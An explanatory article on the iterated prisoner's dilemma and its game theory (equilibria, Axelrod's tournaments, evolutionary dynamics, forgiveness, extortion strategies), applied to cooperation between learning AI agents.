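# The iterated prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation between learning AI agents

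## What is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and why use it for AI agents?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, so a player who defects now can do worse later if the other retaliates. Researchers have long used the iterated game to study how cooperation arises when nobody enforces promises, and they now also use it to study AI agents that learn from experience.

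Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher introduced the game in an experiment that EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* dates to January 1950. They were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. A little later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of two suspects in separate cells so that an audience of psychologists could follow the idea.

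### Two agents with different owners

In this invented example, two haulage firms each use an AI agent to plan routes. Every morning, each agent sends the other a report on road closures and free loading slots. An accurate report helps the competitor but may lose the sender a slot, a risk the sender can avoid by being vague. If both agents report accurately, each firm earns 3 points that day. If both are vague, each earns 1. If only one is vague, its firm alone has full information and earns 5, while the other firm earns 0.

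| Own move | Other agent cooperates (accurate report) | Other agent defects (vague report) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (other gets 3) | S = 0 (other gets 5) |
| Defect | T = 5 (other gets 0) | P = 1 (other gets 1) |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (S). The firms receive the points, which guide the agents only to the extent that the firms have trained or instructed the agents to pursue them.

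This is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. A vague report earns 5 instead of 3 if the other agent reports accurately, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent is vague. Defection therefore dominates, and an agent can work this out from its own payoffs alone. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing only its own.

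The repeated game also requires that 2R > T + S. Otherwise, the two agents could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so each firm averages 2.5 points a day by taking turns and 3 by always cooperating.

These numbers are common in the field. For example, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in its prompt to language models, as described in its appendix.

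### What a known last round does

Suppose the two agents deal with each other for exactly 100 days, and both know it. Day 100 is effectively a one-round game because no days follow it, so both agents defect. On day 99, both know they will defect the next day whatever they do now, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to day 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each firm earns 100 points instead of the 300 it would have earned from steady cooperation. Backward induction also works if the agents don't know the exact length of the game but share knowledge of an upper limit, because they know they would defect on reaching it.

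The two colleagues whom Flood and Dresher recruited did not play like this. They played 100 rounds with somewhat lopsided payoffs, and Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that one cooperated 68 times and the other 78 times. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. One defected in round 99 and both did in round 100, so the end of the game affected their play, but only when it was close.

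One explanation is that the proof requires each player to be sure that the other will reason all the way back from the last round, and to stay sure even after watching the other cooperate for ninety rounds. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is even a small chance that the other simply reciprocates, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end.

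Experiments with language models differ in whether the players know when the game will end. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* gives the current round number and how many rounds remain. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) has one setting in which both players know the number of rounds from the start and another in which the number is arbitrary. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, treats not knowing when the game ends as crucial for cooperation between rational players. If a model cooperates when its prompt counts down the rounds, the standard equilibrium argument for repeated play cannot be the reason. Either the model does not reason backwards from the last round, or it plays on the chance that its opponent does not, or its training has inclined it to cooperate largely regardless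 of the points.

### Strategies for a game without a known end

The usual way to remove a known last round is to end the game at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ, set here at 0.9. The game then lasts ten rounds on average, and however many rounds the agents have played, they can still expect ten more, counting the current one. The same algebra describes a game that never ends, played by agents who value points in the next round at 0.9 times points in the current one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that John Nash pointed out this equivalence in a brief comment on Flood's draft report.

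A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history. Many strategies in the literature depend only on the previous round, and these are called memory-one strategies. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table lists these probabilities in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first.

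| Strategy | Rule | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | cooperate whatever happens | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always Defect | defect whatever happens | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit for Tat | cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (Pavlov) | cooperate first; repeat the last move after T or R, change it after P or S | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Grim Trigger | cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

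The entries can also lie between 0 and 1. A player with the vector (1, 0.3, 1, 0.3) follows Tit for Tat, except that it cooperates 30% of the time after its opponent defects. Tit for Tat is the best known of these rules because it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the early 1980s. William Press and Freeman Dyson later showed that, for many purposes, an analysis of the infinitely repeated game can consider only strategies that remember one round.

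### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Start with the harshest rule. If the other agent plays Grim Trigger, cooperating every day is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ), or 30 points at δ = 0.9. Defecting brings 5 today and 1 on every later day, 14 points in all. In general cooperation holds if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Below it, the future is too short or matters too little for any punishment to outweigh the two extra points an agent gets by defecting now. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both agents are defecting for ever, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate again.

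Tit for Tat punishes each defection once, then cooperates again if the other player does, and an opponent can exploit this. Because Tit for Tat reacts only to the last move, an opponent has just three plans worth comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two. An opponent that alternates defects in one round, then accepts the punishment in the next by cooperating, which gets Tit for Tat to cooperate again. It earns 5 points, then 0, then 5, then 0, and so on.

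| Plan against Tit for Tat | Total at δ = 0.6 | Total at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 7.5 | 30 |
| Defect throughout | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 7.8 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, Grim Trigger would sustain cooperation between the two agents, but an agent facing Tit for Tat would earn more by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always cooperating. Cooperation is the best reply to Tit for Tat only if R/(1 − δ) is at least (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), which gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. Checking only permanent defection would give a threshold of 0.5, which is too low.

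Win-Stay, Lose-Shift fares worse at these payoffs. An agent that always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, because Win-Stay, Lose-Shift tries cooperation again after each mutual defection. At δ = 0.9 the defector's total is 31.1 points, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating. To deter this, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 here, so no continuation probability below 1 is high enough. This result depends on the payoffs. If R were 3.5, a δ of 0.6 would be enough.

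The thresholds depend on the payoffs, so results obtained with one set of payoffs may not hold for another. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) uses payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for which the Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat thresholds are both 0.5.

Tit for Tat has another weakness even where δ is high. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects once by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then keep taking turns defecting. The wronged player would do better to forgive the mistake, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 30 points from that moment, compared with 26.3 for retaliating. So although Tit for Tat is an equilibrium with itself, it is not a subgame-perfect one, which would require its instructions to be best replies after every possible history, including those with mistakes.

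### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

So two sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, but they can also sustain almost anything else. The folk theorem (so called because theorists knew it before anyone published it) is roughly that any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more on average than they could secure against a hostile opponent, and if δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the amount a player can secure is P, here 1 point a round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, gave a standard proof. They also showed that a long but finite game can produce nearly the same range of payoffs if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

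Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose both haulage agents report accurately on odd days, agent A sends vague reports on even days while B still reports accurately, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual defection. A averages about 4 points a day and B about 1.5. At δ = 0.9, B still can't gain by defecting. Its best time to defect is an odd day, when defecting would bring 14 points in total and staying in the arrangement would bring 15.8.

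Two players who both use Always Defect are in equilibrium at every continuation probability δ, because a player who cooperates with an unconditional defector loses a point and doesn't change the opponent's later moves. A high δ therefore makes cooperation possible but not likely. Fudenberg and Maskin made the same point in 1993, writing that "the theory does not make sharp predictions".

The thresholds still help predict whether people will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that in laboratory games where equilibrium could not support cooperation, people cooperated less as they gained experience, and cooperation settled at a low level. Their later survey of many such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), likewise found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium. When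 δ is above the threshold, it remains an open question which of the many equilibria a pair of adapting players will reach, and the answer depends on how they adapt.

### Three ways in which AI agents adapt

AI agents suit this question better than people do in one respect, because a strategy in the repeated game is an algorithm that a developer can write down, train or copy, then run against thousands of others. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this view before language models existed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, conditional strategies make more sense as designs for agents that must play well with many likely opponents than as intentions formed in the middle of a game.

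Tests of language models have also moved closer to situations in which one agent's choice affects another. In a prompt from *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), every model instance has a balance of credits, pays 10 credits of upkeep per round, and faces permanent shutdown if its balance falls below zero. One model picks a package of tasks for itself and a different model, which holds 20 credits and may earn 0 or 100 depending on the pick. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because only one model chooses and the other cannot respond within the round. Repeated play lets agents respond to each other's earlier choices, without a court or a common owner. Other remedies require additional mechanisms, such as the mediators and contracts that *CoopEval* also tests, which the agents propose and then choose by vote.

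"Adaptation" covers three different processes in this research, and they run on different timescales.

Copying successful strategies is the slowest form of adaptation. As a population of agents plays, the strategies that earn the most become more common and the others die out, even if no individual agent learns anything. In AI development, this corresponds to selection among models, prompts and agent designs. A firm selects this way when it tries five versions of its route-planning agent and keeps the one that earned the most, as do customers when they drift towards the agents that served them best.

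During training, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. The agent may play differently after training, even though nobody compared it with rivals or copied it.

In-context learning happens during use, when the agent's weights stay fixed and it responds to what has happened so far in the episode. A language model responds to the text in its prompt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, the prompt includes the history of the game and an instruction to look for patterns in the opponent's behaviour before choosing. A deployed agent that becomes more cautious with a partner halfway through a negotiation is also learning in context.

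One system can combine these processes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* includes agents that see only the last round, so training can give them only memory-one strategies. It also includes agents built on a sequence model, a network that predicts what comes next in a record of play. The researchers train that network afresh on past games in each of 30 phases, which changes its weights. Within a 100-round game, these agents use the full history and can respond to their particular opponent. Selection could be added if someone then kept the trained agents that scored best. An agent may therefore reciprocate within a conversation because training rewarded reciprocity or because developers discarded versions that did not reciprocate, and we cannot tell which from its moves alone.

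Selection and training both need a score, so both are subject to Goodhart's law. The law holds that when people optimise or select for a measure, it tends to lose its connection with what they wanted it to measure. For example, if the haulage firms scored their agents by the number of reports marked "accurate", they might end up with agents that mark every report "accurate" and leave out the useful parts.

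## Which strategies survive when successful ones are copied?

Any model of copying starts from the scores that strategies earn against one another. The best-known scores come from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The tournaments did not include copying, but Axelrod and others soon used the scores to ask which strategies would spread.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a first tournament in which entrants, mostly experts in game theory, submitted 14 programs. Axelrod added one that cooperated at random half the time. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, he repeated the round robin five times. He ranked the programs by their average points per match. Two programs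 that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each.

Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with an average of 504 points. The runner-up had 500, and the random program came last with 276. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a strategy that never defects first.

Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a single match, because it only defects in reply. The score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) shows that its lead came from a few unusual opponents. The eight nice programs all scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. One of the rest, Downing, estimated how its opponent responded to each move and then chose whatever it expected to score the most points. Tit for Tat's responses are very easy to learn, and Downing settled into cooperating with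 it. Tit for Tat scored 597 points in that match, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against Downing.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported that Tit for Tat, which had won the first tournament, also won the second. The 62 entrants in the second tournament knew the results of the first. This time the players didn't know when a match would end. Axelrod drew the match lengths in advance from a distribution with a 0.346% chance of stopping after each move, and the matches averaged 151 rounds.

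In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving Fortran code to repeat this tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly played like Tit for Tat, but it could break out of cycles of retaliation, and it stopped cooperating with opponents that seemed random or hostile. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but with different random numbers Borufsen's program might have won.

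Rapoport and colleagues were more sceptical. They split the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. Tit for Tat also came last when the programs were ranked by matches won, because it won none. That ranking matters less here, because a strategy spreads by earning points, whether or not it outscores a particular opponent. The dependence of Tit for Tat's success on which programs entered is a more serious objection. In the second tournament the programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had designed their programs to work well with something like Tit for Tat.

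### From scores to shares of a population

In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton published "The Evolution of Cooperation" in the journal *Science*. Points now represented offspring, and the players didn't need to reason. Axelrod and Hamilton asked whether a reciprocating strategy could resist newcomers once everyone used it, and how it could get started among defectors.

The standard way to describe such growth is the replicator equation,

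dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is a strategy's share of the population, f is its average score and f̄ is the average score of the whole population. A strategy grows if it scores above average, and it grows faster the larger its lead. In the haulage example, x could be the share of route-planning agents that run a particular prompt.

Suppose every agent in a population plays either Tit for Tat or Always Defect, agents meet at random, and δ is 0.9. The table gives the row strategy's expected total payoff from one repeated game.

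| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 10 |

If Tit for Tat has share x, its average score is 30x + 9(1 − x), or 9 + 21x. Always Defect averages 14x + 10(1 − x), or 10 + 4x. The difference is 17x − 1, so Tit for Tat grows when its share is above 1/17, about 6%, and shrinks when it is below. If the population updates in generations, each strategy's share is multiplied by its score divided by the population's average score. Starting from 10%, Tit for Tat passes half the population in the thirteenth generation and 90% in the sixteenth. Starting from 5%, it dies out.

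The barrier is low because Tit for Tat scores only one point less against a defector than another defector would, losing that point in the opening round. Against another Tit for Tat player, it scores 16 points more than a defector would. The barrier is higher when the game is expected to end sooner. It is one half at δ = 0.6 and about 1 in 575 at the continuation probability in Axelrod's second tournament.

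Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that reciprocators could start from below the barrier by clustering. A few Tit for Tat players would meet each other more often than by chance, while the defectors around them would almost always meet other defectors and earn 10. If a share p of the Tit for Tat players' games are with each other, they average 9 + 21p, which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. Two firms that deploy the same agent and often deal with each other would form such a cluster.

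### Luck in a small population

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out, which doesn't hold when a developer compares twenty agents. The Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, describes selection in a population of fixed size N. At each step, one individual is copied with a probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. If no new variants appear, everyone eventually uses the same strategy.

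A single newcomer then takes over with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the newcomers' average score when there are i of them, gᵢ is the residents' average score at that point, the product runs from i = 1 to k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. If the newcomer scores the same as everyone else, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N.

With N = 20 and the scores in the table above, Tit for Tat is at a disadvantage among defectors until three players use it. A single Tit for Tat player among 19 defectors may still be copied by luck until there are three, and selection then favours the strategy. The single player's strategy has about a 12% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a newcomer that scores the same as everyone else. For a single defector among 19 Tit for Tat players, the chance is about 1 in 15,000.

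### Mistakes and forgiveness

So far every agent has carried out its moves perfectly, but real agents make mistakes. In the haulage example, a report meant to be accurate could arrive garbled and look vague.

Suppose two Tit for Tat players each have a small, equal chance of making the wrong move in any round. They cooperate until the first mistake, then take turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to return them to mutual cooperation or push them into mutual defection, and a mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a very long game, they spend a quarter of the rounds both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns defecting. The four possible outcomes are therefore equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round.

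Rarer mistakes don't change this average, but the players take longer to reach it, so the damage is slight in a game of ten rounds and serious in one of several hundred. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of each move being flipped, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and Tit for Tat dropped below tenth place. They note that the entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the mistakes.

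Generous Tit for Tat is a simple repair. It plays Tit for Tat, except that after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. A larger q ends feuds sooner but makes defection more tempting. To find the largest safe q, consider a player who defects once against Generous Tit for Tat and then goes back to cooperating. The defection brings T − R, or 2 extra points. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the defector R − S, or 3 points. Defecting once doesn't pay as long as

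3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q ≤ 1/3.

A player who defects in every round averages 5q + (1 − q) against Generous Tit for Tat, which is at most 3 if q is at most 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so it is the one that applies in very long games with no discounting. At δ = 0.9, retaliation counts for less because it comes a round after the defection, and the limit falls to about 0.26.

If players forgive a defection with probability q = 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. When mistakes are rare, two such players average close to 3 points a round.

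In 1992, the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated selection among strategies that react only to the other player's last move. Defectors usually spread first, while there were still naive cooperators to exploit. A strategy close to Tit for Tat then displaced them, and was itself displaced by Generous Tit for Tat. Strict retaliation helped eliminate defectors, but it became a handicap once the remaining players were reciprocators who occasionally defected by mistake.

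### Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

Nowak and Sigmund published a second set of simulations in 1993, in which a strategy's next move could also depend on its own last move. A strategy resembling Win-Stay, Lose-Shift usually won these long runs.

When both players use this strategy, they return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. If one defects by accident while both are cooperating, the other receives S and shifts to defection, while the one who defected receives T and keeps defecting. Both then receive P, so both shift back to cooperation.

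Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against Always Cooperate, it receives 5 points and keeps defecting until either player makes another mistake. When mistakes are rare and equally frequent on both sides, it spends half its time exploiting its partner, averaging 4 points a round to Always Cooperate's 1.5. Always Cooperate therefore has difficulty entering a population of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players. It can easily enter a noisy population of Tit for Tat players, because it earns almost 3 points a round there while they earn 2.25 against each other.

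However, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is weak against Always Defect. The defector alternately receives T and P, so in a very long game the residents keep it out only if 2R > T + P. With the payoffs used here, 2R and T + P both equal 6, so the defector does as well as the residents. With discounting at δ = 0.9, it does slightly better, scoring 31.1 points to their 30, as noted earlier.

Lowering the strategy's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 1 to 0.8 fixes this. The defector's total then falls to 29.1, and recovery from mistakes is only a little slower. Even so, a strategy that keeps trying to cooperate with defectors is poorly suited to invading them. At δ = 0.9, plain Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earns 4.7 against Always Defect, while Tit for Tat earns 9. At these payoffs, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cannot grow against Always Defect from any starting share, so another strategy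 must remove the defectors first.

### Why no strategy is permanently safe

The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection removes any rare mutant. This happens if the mutant scores less against residents than residents score against each other. It also happens if those two scores are equal but the mutant scores less against other mutants than residents score against mutants.

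Tit for Tat can resist invasion by Always Defect, but not by Always Cooperate when there are no mistakes. The two strategies then cooperate in every round and both earn 30 in every pairing, so selection favors neither. While there are no defectors, the share of unconditional cooperators changes at random, which biologists call neutral drift. A defector earns 14 against Tit for Tat but 50 against Always Cooperate, so defectors do better than the residents and can spread once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population.

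Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum argued in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, can be evolutionarily stable in the repeated game if the future matters enough. Their argument is that two strategies may behave identically towards each other but respond differently to a third. Two relatives of Tit for Tat illustrate this. Tit for Two Tats defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

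In a population of Tit for Tat, a few players of Tit for Two Tats earn the same as everyone else, because everyone cooperates. This changes if mutation keeps supplying some Suspicious Tit for Tat players, which defect first. Tit for Tat retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting, which earns Tit for Tat a total of 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. Tit for Two Tats ignores the first defection, cooperates from then on and earns 27, so it spreads at Tit for Tat's expense. But Suspicious Tit for Tat earns 32 against Tit for Two Tats, more than the 30 that Tit for Two Tats players earn with each other, so it can spread next.

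Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen call it an indirect invasion when one mutant spreads by chance, without any advantage of its own, and gives an advantage to a second mutant that could not have invaded alone. In their 2018 article "No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma", they argue that every equilibrium can be upset by some sequence of mutants if the set of possible strategies is unrestricted. In their simulations, populations keep moving between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation.

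Always Defect can also be invaded. In a population of defectors, Suspicious Tit for Tat behaves exactly like Always Defect, so it can spread by random drift. At δ = 0.9, once it makes up about 7% of the population, a rare Tit for Tat player earns more than the defectors do.

These results depend on the absence of mistakes. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can make some strategies evolutionarily stable. If every sequence of moves happens occasionally, any difference in how a mutant would respond to one of them eventually shows up in its play. This somewhat strengthens the case for reciprocity in practice, but it doesn't determine which strategies will be stable, and a population of defectors can be one of the stable outcomes.

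Cooperation can be common even when no strategy is stable, because how often a population cooperates depends on how long it spends in each state. One example is a Moran process with 20 players, three strategies (Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate) and no mistakes in play. New variants appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives, and each is equally likely to be either of the two absent strategies.

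| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one Tit for Tat player takes over from Always Defect | 12% | 0.5% |
| Chance that one defector takes over from Tit for Tat | 0.007% | 4.9% |
| Chance that one unconditional cooperator takes over from Tit for Tat | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that one defector takes over from Always Cooperate | 44% | 44% |
| Share of time in which everyone defects | 25% | 94% |
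| Share of time in which everyone cooperates | 75% | 6% |

In both columns the population eventually leaves every state, so no strategy wins permanently. At δ = 0.9 the population still cooperates three quarters of the time, because Tit for Tat returns fairly quickly after each collapse. At δ = 0.6, a lone reciprocator almost never displaces the defectors. The exact percentages would change with a larger set of strategies. Someone running a population of agents needs to know how long cooperation lasts and how soon it returns, and a proof that no state is stable doesn't establish either.

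### How far a winner depends on the field

If success depends on who else is present, a strategy tuned to a known set of opponents should do better than one designed from general principles. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by training new strategies against more than 170 opponents from a software library, which drew on the literature and on contributions from volunteers. Despite the title, most of the training was a form of selection. They scored each of 40 candidates by its points against the opponents, kept the best ten, filled the other places with altered and recombined versions, and repeated this for 500 generations.

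A tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds a match, was then repeated 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and Tit for Tat won none of the repetitions. The best strategy, which averaged 2.96 points a round, was a lookup table that chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two.

The best of the trained strategies never defected first, and they cooperated fully with other strong players. They did better than other strategies by retaliating quickly and by taking points from weaker ones. Always Defect outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, but its total score was too low for the top fifteen. Strategies designed to extort their opponents, which the next section examines, had the same problem.

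This is good evidence that a strategy doesn't have to be simple to succeed, although people had often concluded from Axelrod's results that it did. It is weaker evidence that the trained strategies play well in general, because they competed largely against the opponents they had trained on. Harper and colleagues write that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

Adding noise changed the ranking. When each move had a 5% chance of being flipped, the winner was a program that a person had designed to cope with such noise, followed by two strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained with noise. The lookup table that won the noiseless tournament fell out of the top fifteen. At 1% noise, a different strategy won.

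Knight and colleagues later added between one and four newcomers to Axelrod's second tournament, in almost 79 million combinations. Tit for Tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added. When they put all 272 available strategies into one tournament, the trained lookup table won, and the highest of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. Tit for Tat usually won when a few newcomers joined a field full of reciprocators, but it had no such advantage once most of the field consisted of other strategies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a related study of 195 strategies, also found that winners adapt to their surroundings and tend to be slightly envious, contrary to Axelrod's advice.

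The reward used in training matters as much as the choice of opponents. Harper and colleagues also trained some strategies to maximise their chance of taking over a population in a Moran process, instead of their points. Two of these learned a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets a strategy recognise its own copies and treat everyone else differently. Both ranked in the top fifteen by matches won in the noiseless tournament, but neither ranked in the top fifteen by points.

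## Can one player extort another, and does extortion last?

Strategies designed to extort their opponents did poorly in Harper and colleagues' tournaments, which ranked players by total points. In a single long match they are much more effective. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. For extortion, the relation is

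own payoff − P = χ × (other player's payoff − P).

A player's surplus is their average payoff minus P, the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ (chi) is the extortioner's surplus divided by the other player's, so the two surpluses are equal at χ = 1. At χ = 3 and P = 1, an extortioner who averages 2.5 points a round leaves the other player with 1.5.

### Building an extortion strategy

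Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant" because their proof works by making a determinant equal zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave a simpler proof, which also shows how to build the strategy. For χ = 3, start with the expression

(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other player's payoff − 1).

This number is positive after a round in which the extortioner got more than its three-to-one share, and negative after one in which it got less. The extortioner's chance of cooperating starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, and is then changed in proportion to this number.

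| Last round (own move first) | Payoffs (own, other) | Expression | Divided by 26 | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more keeps the chances between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson used 26 in their own example.

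Over a match, the changes add up to the chance of cooperating at the end minus the chance at the start, which can't be more than 1. Their average over many rounds is therefore close to zero, and so is the expression. This makes the extortioner's surplus three times the other player's. The argument holds however the other player chooses its moves, so a longer memory doesn't help that player escape extortion.

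The match has to be long, because after n rounds the expected average of the expression can still differ from zero by up to 26/n points. That is about 0.05 points over 500 rounds but 2.6 points over ten, the average length of a game at δ = 0.9. The payoffs in the rest of this section are long-run averages per round, with no discounting and no mistakes.

### Why an adapting opponent gives in

Suppose the other player always cooperates. The extortioner defects with probability 4/26 after mutual cooperation and cooperates with probability 7/26 after exploiting the other player. On average, therefore, both players cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds, and the extortioner exploits the cooperator in the other 4/11. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73 points, and the cooperator averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11.

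The cooperator would still earn less by cooperating less. The table gives the payoffs when the other player cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds.

| Other player cooperates in | Other player earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

More complicated plans don't beat full cooperation either. Because the ratio of the surpluses is fixed, the other player can earn more only if the two players earn more in total. With a three-to-one split, the total is highest when the other player always cooperates and the extortioner cooperates in some rounds and defects in others.

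A learner that starts from Always Defect has a reason to move toward cooperation from the first step. Suppose it cooperates once after mutual defection and then goes back to defecting. It loses 1 point in the round where it cooperates. The extortioner may then cooperate for a while, and the learner gets 5 points instead of 1 in each of those rounds. There are 7/13 of these rounds on average, which adds 2.15 points. Overall, the learner gains an average of 1.15 points, and the extortioner gains three times as much.

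Press and Dyson tested extortion numerically, using an extortion factor of 5 against an opponent that kept making small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own score. In every run, the opponent reached the highest score the extortioner's strategy allowed, 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

They contrasted this kind of opponent with one that understands that the extortioner might change its strategy. For that opponent, the game resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusing to cooperate lowers the opponent's payoff now, but it may lead the extortioner to lower χ. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, refusal achieves nothing.

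Extortion therefore depends on the extortioner staying committed to its strategy. Hilbe and colleagues point out that once the other player always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 points instead of 3.73 by always defecting. If it did, the other player would no longer have any reason to cooperate.

### Extortioners in a population

When two extortioners meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both earn 1 point a round. The table shows how this χ = 3 strategy does against the strategies from earlier sections.

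| Strategy | Earns against an extortioner | Extortioner earns against it | Earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 3 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

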